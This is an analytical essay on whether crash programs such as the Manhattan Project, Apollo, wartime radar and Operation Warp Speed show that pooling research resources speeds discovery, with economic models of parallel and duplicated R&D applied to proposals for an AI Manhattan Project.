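# Wartime and crash research programs as evidence on whether pooling resources speeds discovery

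## What pooling research means, and how to tell whether it saved time

A crash research program accepts much higher cost and waste to reach a technical goal sooner. The best known is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Politicians and scholars often group it with three other American efforts: the wartime work on radar; the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the moon; and Operation Warp Speed, which backed COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. They conclude from all four that one large united effort reaches a discovery sooner than many small ones. Gross and Sampat recount in an essay on wartime research that advocates cited the Manhattan Project in support of the moon landing in the 1960s, the War on Cancer some fifty years ago, and more recently climate technology and COVID-19 vaccines.

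AI is the latest case. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the reasoning, which is that centralization could speed up an American national project and extend its lead.

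Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that bringing American computing power for AI under one organisation would move the growth of training runs forward by about a year, and that a full national project with spending on the scale of Apollo would move it forward by about two. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, accepts that merged computing power would help. It leaves open whether that benefit would outweigh more bureaucracy, less innovation from fewer projects, and the chance that China would centralize in response.

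### Five ingredients under one name

Pooling, or consolidation, means putting separate organisations' resources under one plan and one allocating authority, with shared results. Its opposite is dispersed effort, in which several organisations work on the same problem with their own money, plans and secrets. People who praise pooling may mean up to five things: more money, parallel approaches, shared results, one authority to decide, and priority over scarce materials.

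Money saves time when a step is waiting for funds, or when it pays for at-risk investment, which means building production capacity before anyone knows whether the product works. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, calls at-risk investment "perhaps the single key feature" of Warp Speed, because most of the other features do not work without it. A crash program also has to tolerate very large cost overruns. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time, compared with an early estimate of about $148 million.

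Parallel approaches are different solutions to one problem that a program pursues at the same time. The Manhattan Project built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, and Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates on three technologies. Rival companies also try different things at once, but without a shared plan. A central funder can deliberately support a range of approaches, including some that look unpromising and that no company would back alone.

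Shared results let one team avoid another team's dead ends. Teams don't need a common budget for this, since scientific publication already spreads some results, but publication alone can work badly. Gross and Sampat describe pandemic research outside vaccines as fragmented, with researchers crowding onto the same questions and leaving gaps elsewhere, and with no clearing house to sort the many papers.

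Putting one authority in charge saves the time that agencies and firms spend asking each other for permission. Moncef Slaoui and General Gustave Perna, who ran Warp Speed, could make most decisions without anyone's approval and coordinate across government departments.

Priority is the legal right to receive supplies first. The Manhattan Project had it through a top wartime rating, and Warp Speed had it through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its own orders first. Priority creates no new steel or glass vials, so the favoured project gains time by delaying other buyers, and histories of that project rarely include the delay.

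A program can have some of these ingredients without the others. Between 1975 and 1980, the US government spent an average of $7 billion a year, in 2008 dollars, on energy technology research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), this matched Apollo's yearly average, yet most observers rate the energy programs as less successful. Apollo had a single goal, while the energy programs were meant to provide diverse energy sources, commercial products and a cleaner environment, and private buyers had to want the result. This suggests that money alone doesn't explain Apollo's success, though the goals differ too much for a clean test.

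The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that paid for American radar research, controlled funding and priorities centrally but spread the work among firms and universities through more than 2,200 contracts. It concentrated the effort for complex systems such as radar, but funded many separate investigators for problems that divide easily, such as the search for malaria drugs.

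The AI proposals vary just as much in what they would pool. The commission's plan, as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* describes it, would give several companies contracts and a top priority rating for their supplies, but the companies would still work separately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied countries pool funds for the expensive computing clusters on which developers train the largest models.

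The Genesis Mission, a US program begun in November 2025, links AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories to speed up science. Officials liken its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Yet its first round went to 278 projects across 342 institutions, with universities leading 168 of the projects, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) reject the Manhattan Project label and prefer Apollo, which they see as a whole-of-society initiative, to the narrowly focused bomb project.

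So a precedent may support one of these plans without supporting another. If most of the time the Manhattan Project saved came from building three kinds of plant at once and having priority access to materials, that would be a good argument for government money and priority ratings in AI, but a poor one for merging the companies.

### Discovery against scale-up

The common claim is that pooling resources speeds discovery, which means finding out that something works and how. Development turns that knowledge into a working product, and scale-up makes the product in quantity. A program can be fast at one stage and slow at another. Two of Warp Speed's vaccines got through clinical trials in ten months, but by the end of January 2021 the United States had received only 63 million of the 300 million doses the program set out to deliver, because there weren't enough factories, supplies and trained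 workers.

D'Souza and colleagues say a crash program fits technologies in the middle of the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic research) to 9 (in actual use). Technologies near the top leave little to invent, while those near the bottom are so early that nobody can specify what the finished product should do, so the program has no clear target to fund. Messenger RNA vaccines were at about level 6 or 7 just before the pandemic, after a decade of public funding for the underlying science.

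"Crash programs can consolidate and apply new science, but they rarely generate it", they write. Their direct evidence is a contrast between wartime vaccine programs. An American commission built on research from the 1930s to produce a licensed flu vaccine in under two years, while crash programs against anthrax and other poorly understood pathogens failed. The contrast fits their claim, but it comes from one field and a handful of cases.

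Stages also differ in how many serial steps they contain. Each of these steps must wait for earlier ones, so more money cannot make them run side by side. Berg and Ho's one-year and two-year figures concern scale-up, or how soon someone could run a much larger version of a kind of training that companies already do. Even for scale-up, they list serial steps as a reason for doubt, because developers need trial runs at intermediate sizes before they risk a very large one.

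### The date that nobody observed

The time a program saved is the date the result would have come without it, minus the date it did come. Historians can look up only the second date. The first is a counterfactual, and most popular claims use whatever figure is easiest to find.

To tell how much time Warp Speed saved, we have to estimate how long companies would have taken to develop a vaccine in the same pandemic without it. They would still have had enormous demand and the same decade of earlier research on coronaviruses and messenger RNA. They might well have needed more than the ten months the program took, but it is hard to believe they would have needed ten years. D'Souza and colleagues repeat the usual claim that the program cut a typical ten-year timeline to ten months, but ten years is how long a vaccine takes in ordinary times, when a company tests one step before paying for the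 next and loses little by selling a year later.

The starting date is also a problem. The government launched Warp Speed in May 2020, and vaccinations began in December, about seven months later. A ten-month run that finished in time for those vaccinations must have started before the program existed.

The program may still have been worth the money. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day, against an official program budget of $18 billion, so saving a single day would have covered the cost. The program's value for money is therefore almost no guide to how much time it saved, because a gain of three weeks and a gain of three years would both look excellent.

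Attributing any time saved to pooling is even harder. Warp Speed combined money, parallel candidates, central command and supply priority, and researchers can't tell from a single case what would have happened if one of them had been missing. They have four designs that give a better estimate of when a result would have arrived without pooling than a comparison with the typical case does.

One way to tell whether pooling saved time is to follow a single project through its reorganisation and compare its pace before and after. The problem and many of the people stay the same, but governments tend to consolidate research when something else has just changed. The United States entered the war in December 1941, and President Roosevelt gave his tentative approval for a bomb the following month. Any jump in pace after that could come from the new organisation, the war, or scientific results that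 had made the project worth reorganising.

Rival countries can be compared because they pursued the same goal in the same years. But they also differ in wealth, industry and exposure to attack, results leak between them, and a country that finished late may have made little effort. D'Souza and colleagues write that without a special mission the United States would not have built an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany. Germany never built one, so there is no German date to compare with.

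An analyst can calculate the missing date with a model that describes how a project moves from inputs to result, by changing one input and reading off the new date. The danger is that the assumptions already determine the answer. Berg and Ho measure their gain against an earlier projection in which training runs keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade, and they assume ample investment and political support. They acknowledge leaving out the higher chip prices that such a project would cause.

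Surveys of many programs come closest to a statistical test, and they can separate the effects of different ingredients if the programs differ enough. Their results depend on who chooses the programs, and lists tend to favour successes. D'Souza and colleagues built theirs by asking a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for important government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline. They then removed the obvious misfits and kept the projects that cost more than $1 billion. They concede that the choice is subjective. Their table gives dates, goals and costs for eleven programs, but not how long each goal would have taken without the program.

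### The four programs side by side

In the table below, costs in 2008 dollars come from the Congressional Research Service, and costs in 2023 dollars come from D'Souza and colleagues. The radar row relies on Gross and Sampat, whose cost figure covers all of the wartime research office's contracts, across dozens of technologies.

| Program | Dates | Cost in constant dollars | Stated goal | How far pooled |
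|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $22 billion (2008); $37 billion (2023) | Build an atomic bomb | Very far: one command and budget, several approaches at once, first call on materials |
| Wartime radar | 1940–1945 | Part of more than $9 billion in recent dollars for the whole office | Equipment that the military asked for, with no single end point | Partly: central money and priorities, contracts with firms and universities, radar work more concentrated than most |
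| Apollo | 1961–1972 | $98 billion (2008); $177 billion (2023) | Land Americans on the moon and return them safely | Far: one agency, one budget, one command |
| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–2021 | $21 billion (2023) | 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine | Partly: public money, common trial standards and supply priority, while companies kept their own vaccines |

The cost figures are somewhat suspect. Of the two sources for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, one puts the Manhattan Project's cost 68 percent higher than the other does, and Apollo's 81 percent higher. If the sources differed only in the year of the dollar, both costs would rise by the same proportion, so the sources must also differ in what they count or how they adjust for inflation. For Warp Speed, D'Souza and colleagues list $21 billion in their table but also report official accounts of $18 billion, and two officials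 put the spending at $26–30 billion.

These differences affect plans for AI. Berg and Ho base the budget of their hypothetical project on the peak share of national income that the United States gave to NASA, which they put at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion a year today. The Congressional Research Service counts Apollo separately from NASA's other work and gives a peak of 0.4 percent, the same as for the Manhattan Project. At that share, the yearly budget would be about $122 billion.

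## Economic models of parallel, pooled and duplicated research

Estimating how much time research spending saves requires a model of how research effort produces results, and economists have built several since the 1950s. Some show an advantage for one large plan and others for many separate efforts, mostly because economists made different assumptions about how much separate teams learn from each other.

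### Trying several approaches at once

Suppose there are four possible approaches to a problem, each with an independent 30% chance of working within a year. The chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one works is 76%. In general, the chance of at least one success is P = 1 − qᴺ, where N is the number of approaches and q is each one's chance of failing. Each extra approach adds less than the one before it. The second adds 21 percentage points, the third 15, the fourth 10 and the fifth 7.

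The formula is too optimistic if all the approaches could fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nothing can work because the science isn't ready, but each approach still has a 30% chance overall. Then each approach must work 37.5% of the time in the other 80% of cases. All four fail in 15% of those cases, so the overall chance that something works is 0.8 × 85%, or 68%. More approaches would raise this towards 80% but not past it.

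The economics of parallel approaches began at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In the 1950s the Air Force tried to specify a whole weapon system before development began, which RAND's economists thought was a mistake. Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that Armen Alchian and a colleague argued in 1954 for diversity as the principle of choice, and that Kenneth Arrow wrote a year later that avoiding duplication is not necessarily a virtue.

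*The Decision Making Problem in Development*, by their colleague Burton Klein (1962), drew its evidence mainly from about fifty case studies. In one study of six fighter planes, four ended up with engines their designers hadn't planned for, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Of 24 weapon projects begun after the Second World War, only three kept their original engine. If first estimates are this unreliable, a planner who picks the best-looking design at the start will often pick the wrong one.

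Klein didn't think parallel work was always justified. If the only way to find out whether a $100 million system works is to spend the whole $100 million, the developer may as well go ahead with the most promising design. But if cheap early tests can remove much of the doubt, it is worth developing two designs for a while and then dropping one. He told *Fortune* readers that military research needed "more competition, duplication, and 'confusion'", according to Acquisition Talk's *Armen Alchian’s radical proposal for military R&D* (2020).

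Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modeled parallel development mathematically. He concluded that it suits projects that seek a large technical advance, where nobody knows which design is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the full system. He used the atomic bomb as an example. He also objected to calling such work duplication, because the designs differ.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) works through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and flying it shows whether the design is good, which has a 40% chance, or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, and finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes one good design if it has any, and otherwise finishes a poor one. The table shows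 the results.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost of each extra month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | – |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | None: it is also cheaper |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.6 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.8 million |

A second prototype saves both time and money, because it makes the Air Force less likely to be stuck with a poor design. If a month's delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, three prototypes are the best choice. Other RAND research, which Lenfle cites from a 1960 book by Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, similarly found that the benefit of extra trials falls quickly beyond three or four.

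That rule of thumb holds only when each approach has fairly good odds. If each has a 5% chance of success, four approaches together have only a 19% chance, and it takes about 60 to reach 95%. A search for a drug among thousands of compounds is closer to this case than to Nelson's fighter.

Scherer also points out that Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once, but did not consider building them one after another. The Air Force could build one, drop it if it is poor, and then build the next. With up to three prototypes in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building three at once therefore saves about 19 months and costs about $10 million more than building up to three in sequence.

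These results support trying more approaches, which doesn't require a single authority. If four rival companies each back a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 76%. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". In his fighter example, a single buyer adds the power to stop work on the losing designs. This saves money but doesn't bring the first success sooner unless the buyer moves the freed people and funds to the winning design.

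There is a better argument here for public money, because companies usually capture only part of an invention's benefit and so pay for fewer approaches than would be best for society. Scherer notes that a race to be first can narrow this gap. A government could fill the rest by funding separate companies.

### Why the last months cost the most

Once a program has chosen its approaches, it can still go faster by spending more. Scherer and Merton Peck argued in 1962 that a developer can do this in three ways: by adding people to a task, by starting one test before the previous one has yielded all its information, and by running approaches in parallel. Each added person contributes less than the last, and early starts and parallel approaches produce work that the program later discards. The resulting time-cost trade-off curve gets steeper as the schedule gets shorter.

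Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed that uncertainty alone is enough to produce this curve. He assumed that all approaches have the same cost and the same independent chance of success, that each takes one period, and that one success is enough. If a program spreads N approaches evenly over T periods at a cost of M each, then:

Expected cost = (NM/T) × (1 + q^(N/T) + q^(2N/T) + …), with T terms in the bracket.

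Each term after the 1 is the chance that every approach tried so far has failed and the program has to pay for another round. For example, ten approaches with a 20% chance each have an 89% chance of success together. The unit of cost is one approach, and the expected time counts a project that runs out of approaches as finished.

| Schedule | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.46 periods | 4.46 |
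| Two at a time | 2.48 periods | 4.96 |
| Five at a time | 1.33 periods | 6.64 |
| All ten at once | 1 period | 10 |

Going from one at a time to two at a time cuts the expected time by almost half and raises the cost by only 11%. Going from five at a time to all ten saves a third of a period and raises the cost by half. Haste also adds more to the cost when the target chance of success is higher. Scherer found that running everything at once costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading it over 25 periods if the target is 99%, but only 1.4 times as much if it is 50%. Crash programs usually aim for near certainty, so haste raises their costs more.

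Some practitioners disagreed that speed raises costs. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, told Scherer and others in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He had a point about slow projects, which keep paying for staff and buildings while little gets done. On Scherer's curve, too, going faster saves money up to a certain pace and raises costs only beyond it.

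Measuring the time-cost curve is hard because, as Scherer says, nobody can repeat a research project under controlled conditions. Economists summarise the curve as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which cost rises when a project takes 1% less time. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, studied what determines this elasticity in 29 product innovations. They also calculated how fast each project should have gone to maximise profit, but relied on the managers' own estimates to do so.

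Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, estimated time-cost curves for twenty projects in which companies built factories abroad with American technology. Faster projects cost more, and the elasticity of cost with respect to time was higher where nobody had used the technology commercially before. This suggests that crash programs, which usually deal with new technology, may be especially expensive to speed up. But these were ordinary company projects, so they don't show how steep the curve gets at the pace of a wartime program.

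Military projects seem to follow Klein's advice to learn cheaply before spending heavily. The economist Frank Lichtenberg, using Defense Department data, found that the rate of spending on a project tends to rise as it nears completion. If that is typical, a large sum of money will do less good at the start of a program than later, when its managers know what to build.

Scherer's rule is that a program should keep spending more to finish sooner until saving another month would cost as much as a month of benefits is worth. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, apply this rule to wars and pandemics, where the benefits are so large that spending too little is a much worse mistake than spending too much.

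Even so, it is often more profitable to pause once and check the results. In his 2011 paper, Scherer considers trials that cost $1,000 each and have a 1% chance of success, with a success worth $25,000 a year. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable plan is 108 trials, with a 66% chance of success. If they can be spread over two years, the best plan allows for up to 174 trials, with an 83% chance of success and an expected time of 1.4 years. Two rounds earn substantially more than one, even though Scherer assumes that nothing is learned from failures, but third and fourth rounds add little.

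The trade-off therefore favours organisations with a lot of money and a lot to gain from speed, which in an emergency are usually governments. It also limits the effect of pooling budgets, since doubling a program's spending usually shortens it by much less than half.

### Steps that have to wait

Serial steps set a minimum time for a project whatever its budget. Suppose a project would take ten years, four of them for serial steps. If more money doubles the speed of the other six years of work, the project takes seven years, which is 1.43 times as fast. If it makes that work ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 years. Even an unlimited budget cannot cut the time below four years, so the project can go at most 2.5 times as fast. This limit is 1 divided by the serial share, here 1/0.4. Computer scientists use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, for calculations split between processors.

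Klein's case studies show these steps in engineering. To make a new machine reliable, engineers run it until it breaks, fix the cause, and run it again under harder conditions. They can't fix a fault before a test has revealed it. Klein looked at a dozen postwar American radar programs, all based on well-known principles. In all but two, development cost several times as much after the first full test as before it. These figures measure spending, not time, but they suggest that much of the work could not begin until the test was over.

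The serial share is partly a matter of choice, though, because at-risk investment removes any waiting that is due only to financial caution. If half of the four serial years in the example were of this kind, the shortest possible time would fall to two years and the maximum speedup would rise from 2.5 times to 5. Money can't remove the rest of the waiting, such as the months it takes to see whether vaccinated volunteers fall ill.

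This part of the theory favours funders who can afford to lose money, whether or not they pool anything else. A single authority may also help by shortening the gaps between serial steps. Neither advantage depends on how many researchers the program employs, so merging research teams does not speed up the steps that must be done in sequence.

### What a merger adds when labs keep secrets

The calculation that most directly supports pooling concerns labs that work on the same thing without telling each other. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose a lab's pace of progress is a × R^λ, where R is its research input (people, money or equipment), a is a constant, and λ is the returns to parallel effort. When λ is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the pace, because researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

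If N equal labs share nothing, each has to discover everything for itself and progresses at a rate of a × R^λ. A merged lab has an input of N × R and progresses at a × (NR)^λ, which is N^λ times as fast. With four labs and λ = 0.5, the merger doubles the pace, so a result that was two years away arrives in one.

If N labs share all their results immediately, each already benefits from the work of all N, so the field moves as fast as it would if they merged.

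Real labs are somewhere in between. They publish some results, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. Let f be the fraction of each lab's work that the others can use. Each lab then has an effective input of R × (1 + f(N − 1)), and merging speeds it up by (N / (1 + f(N − 1)))^λ. For four labs with λ = 0.5:

| Share of each lab's work that the others can use | Pace after merging, compared with before |
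|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 times |
| 25% | 1.51 times |
| 50% | 1.26 times |
| 75% | 1.11 times |
| 100% | 1.00 times |

Even a modest spillover between labs removes much of the gain from merging them. If each lab can already use a quarter of the others' work, the merger speeds up research by 51% instead of 100%.

The gain from pooling also depends on λ and on how unequal the labs are. Merging four equal labs that share nothing makes research 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.25 and 2.8 times as fast if it is 0.75. If one lab already has half of the field's research input and λ is 0.5, merging the whole field makes that lab's work only 1.41 times as fast, and the leading lab usually determines when a discovery is made.

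The serial limit also applies. If 40% of the work is serial and a merger doubles the pace of the rest, the whole project goes 1.43 times as fast. The formula also leaves out the time lost to merging. If the reorganisation stopped all work for six months before the pace doubled, a problem that was two years away would take a year and a half instead of one year.

Under the N^λ formula, secretive organisations gain from pooling, but a field that publishes freely has little reason to pool. Even secretive organisations don't need to merge, because an agreement to share results would bring the same gain. Gross and Sampat give the example of the penicillin program in the Second World War, in which the government's research office passed information between researchers while protecting data that might be proprietary.

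### Crowding, and what a planner can do about it

Labs that share results can still choose the same things to work on, sometimes by chance. In his 2011 paper, Scherer simulated research as throwing darts at random at a board with 100 possible payoffs. With 100 throws, about 36 hit a payoff that an earlier throw had hit, while with five throws this happened only occasionally. A handful of labs choosing at random among many possible directions would rarely pick the same one.

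But labs don't choose at random. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* explains that many of the possible strategies for solving a scientific problem are public knowledge, and that this is also true, to a lesser extent, in applied research. Labs that read the same papers will tend to find the same directions promising. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) go further, arguing that even when any firm is free to enter any line of research, too many may systematically choose certain ones. D'Souza and colleagues use this idea in their analysis of Warp Speed.

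Teams can all choose the same problem without any of them making a mistake. For example, four teams might choose between two problems, one worth 100 to solve and the other worth 60. Each team has a 30% chance of solving the problem it works on, and teams on the same problem are equally likely to get the reward. If all four work on the first problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 76%, so each team's expected reward is 19. A team that switched to the second problem would have an expected reward of only 18, so none switches.

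The fourth team on the first problem adds only about 10 to the expected value for society, because the other three would probably have solved it anyway. On the second problem it would add 18, so moving it there raises the total expected value from 76 to 84, or by about 10%. The teams don't make this move themselves because each counts its whole expected reward, including the part it takes from the others.

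A planner who knows the values could assign the fourth team to the second problem. According to Gross and Sampat, the wartime research office did something like this for malaria, where researchers studied thousands of compounds. The office surveyed the candidates and divided them up so that every type was covered without needless repetition. A funder who paid extra for neglected problems could get the same effect while leaving the teams independent.

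A merger is a less reliable remedy. *The road not taken* models how competing firms choose research projects. In the model, a merger reduces duplication but also reduces the variety of projects firms develop, while more intense competition reduces duplication and increases variety. If the model is right, duplication in an industry is a poor reason to reduce the number of firms. The paper's introduction uses the example of the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which would have cut the Defense Department's suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. The US Department of Justice blocked the merger in 1998.

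### When the planner is wrong

The planner in the crowding example knew what each problem was worth and how likely each team was to succeed. If planners are often wrong about this, a single plan can be worse than several uncoordinated ones, because a mistake in it affects every team.

In the earlier example, four independent labs with a 30% chance each had a 76% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that a single planner funds four projects that all depend on one idea, which has a 50% chance of being a dead end. Each project still has a 30% chance overall, so it works 60% of the time if the idea is sound. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49%, slightly below the 51% chance with two independent labs.

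Scherer warned in 1966 that when a large organisation runs several approaches at once, they all tend to follow the fairly narrow line that its scientific leaders prefer. His example was the Air Force's early preference for heat sinks, which protect a warhead during re-entry by absorbing heat in a mass of material. He also thought that competition gives researchers the strongest incentives when there are only a few rivals, and that the benefit probably declines as more compete for the same prize.

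Funding some unpromising approaches alongside the promising ones is a safeguard. It was worth doing for the atomic bomb, because the people choosing between methods of making its explosive material changed their rankings several times between 1940 and 1943. Gross and Sampat say that the wartime research office often paid for rival efforts when nobody knew which would succeed. For penicillin, it supported both a large effort to make the drug synthetically and a separate one to produce more of it naturally. Different approaches can therefore survive under a single authority, but only if it keeps funding them.

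Another weakness of parallel approaches is that teams working at the same time can't use each other's finished results. In Scherer's 1966 model, the case for working in sequence gets stronger if each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, and the case for parallel work gets stronger if parallel teams help each other. Scherer suspected, though, that ideas pass more usefully from earlier projects to later ones.

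*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) compares two strategies in a simulation. One sends out several independent teams and picks the best result at the end. The other lets a team change its plans and even its goals as it learns. The teams search for a good design on a "rugged landscape", where each point is a combination of design choices and its height is the payoff. The landscape has many peaks, so a team that only makes small improvements can get stuck on a low one. In some runs the payoff also depends on factors that nobody knew about at the start ("unforeseeable uncertainty").

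If there are no unforeseen factors, the best number of parallel trials rises with the complexity of the problem. If there are unforeseen factors, the best number may fall as complexity rises, because the trials become less informative about how the design will really perform. Trial-and-error learning works better than parallel trials when there are unforeseen factors and the team can't test its design under realistic conditions. A vaccine program can test its candidates on thousands of people before choosing, so it suits parallel trials better than research whose real test comes only after the product is in use.

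D'Souza and colleagues apply similar reasoning to cancer. They think the research may still be so fundamental that discoveries have to build on each other, with little chance that any of several competing technologies would quickly produce a cure. They therefore defend the modest budget of the US government's Cancer Moonshot, $1.8 billion over seven years, against critics who blame the program for not finding a notable cure.

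## Project history: the Manhattan Project, 1939–1945

In the economic models, extra spending shortens a project when it pays for several approaches at once, or for construction that starts before testing is finished. The Manhattan Project is the usual example of both. It can also serve as a before-and-after test, because many of the same physicists worked on uranium in America throughout these years while the organisation overseeing them kept changing. The table divides the 79 months between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic explosion into five phases.

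| Phase | Dates | Length | Organisation and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government program | December 1938 – October 1939 | 10 months | University laboratories |
| Uranium Committee | October 1939 – June 1940 | 8 months | A small advisory committee, with $6,000 to start |
| Uranium Committee under the wartime research agencies | June 1940 – December 1941 | 18 months | Growing research contracts |
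| All-out research effort | December 1941 – June 1942 | 6 months | Three main research centres under Vannevar Bush, head of the wartime research office |
| Army control | June 1942 – July 1945 | 37 months | About $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 |

So it took 36 months to reach the decision to go all out, and 43 more to produce an explosion.

### From fission to an all-out effort

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, found that a uranium atom sometimes splits when a neutron, an uncharged particle, hits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. *Big Science*, a historian's account of the Manhattan Project, reports that laboratories around the world repeated the result within days (Goldberg 1995), and ordinary scientific publication was enough for them to do so.

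The refugee physicist Leo Szilard, who wanted the American government to act, got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but the man who carried it couldn't see the president until October. Roosevelt replied on 19 October that he had set up a committee, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The committee met two days later. Its report mentioned the possibility of a bomb and asked for only 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, as Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history the government released in 1945.

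In his memo *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) blamed the next two years of slow progress on a lack of money and on officials who stopped the scientists from working with industrial firms. He wrote that in June 1940 a committee under the chemist Harold Urey recommended about $500,000 for a large test of the chain reaction. Officials dissolved the committee right after its first meeting because some members were recent immigrants and Congress might later object. Eugene Wigner, another refugee physicist, then left the uranium work for about six months.

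That $500,000 was about 0.03% of what the project eventually cost. Szilard thought that a small sum can achieve a lot at the start of a new line of work, and that huge sums often can't speed it up much. If he was right, a slightly larger research budget and officials who would listen could have prevented most of the delay in 1940 without a crash program.

In April 1941 Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the work was worth continuing during the war. The physicist Arthur Compton replied with *Report of the Uranium Committee*, which recommended six months of intensified effort. Goldberg puts the proposed budget at $350,000 and says the committee discussed radioactive poisons and ship engines but saw only a slim chance of a bomb. A second report in July recommended much the same.

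A few days later Bush received a draft from the MAUD Committee, which the British had set up in 1940 to find out whether a nuclear weapon was possible. In it, the committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, would make an enormous explosion. Existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and it could be ready in about two years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. Bush went back to the Academy in October to ask the narrower question of whether engineers could build a bomb. This time the Academy's committee answered that a bomb within several years was a virtual certainty, at a cost of $133 million, 380 times what it had suggested in May.

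The new estimate came after the British report but before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December, so American entry into the war can't explain it. Central control doesn't explain it either, because Bush's office had existed since June and he had been responsible for the uranium work for a year before that. The Americans now had new information and a different question. The British were thinking only about a bomb, while American scientists were divided between bombs and power, and a result from a separate organisation in another country corrected them. An American committee then checked the British findings and had confirmed by early December that a bomb was theoretically possible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

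The war probably did affect the scale and urgency of what followed. On 18 December, James Conant, the Harvard president who supervised the uranium work for Bush, announced the all-out effort to the project's scientists. Smyth describes the atmosphere as one of enthusiasm and urgency.

### Building before the science was finished

According to Gross and Sampat (2022) in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Bush's office paid for the research through roughly 100 contracts. It could not easily pay for factories, so Bush turned to the Army Corps of Engineers, whose wartime budget was so large that he could hide the project in it without asking Congress for money. Roosevelt approved the plan on 17 June 1942, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Manhattan Project*, and the research contracts moved to the Army a year later.

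The transfer to the Army changed little by itself. The Army's first commander made slow progress over the summer, and Bush asked for someone more aggressive. In September the Army appointed Leslie Groves, an engineer. His project had priority for scarce materials over the munitions, rubber and aviation fuel programs, and the secretary of war backed him whenever anyone challenged that priority. Goldberg says that Groves had committed more than $500 million by the end of December, nearly four times what the Academy's committee had expected the whole bomb to cost.

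Groves did this without knowing how much he needed to produce. In October 1942 he asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of the material for one bomb was, and they told him it was right to within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true amount could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. He compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

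A manufacturer would normally have finished the research, then built a pilot plant and learned from it before building the factory. Groves decided in late 1942 to skip the pilot plants and go straight to full-size ones. "We could never afford the luxury of awaiting the proof of one step," he later wrote in a memoir that Lenfle quotes. Lenfle and his colleague Christoph Loch argue that most of today's project managers would find this approach distasteful because they are trained to finish each phase before starting the next. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* quotes the argument.

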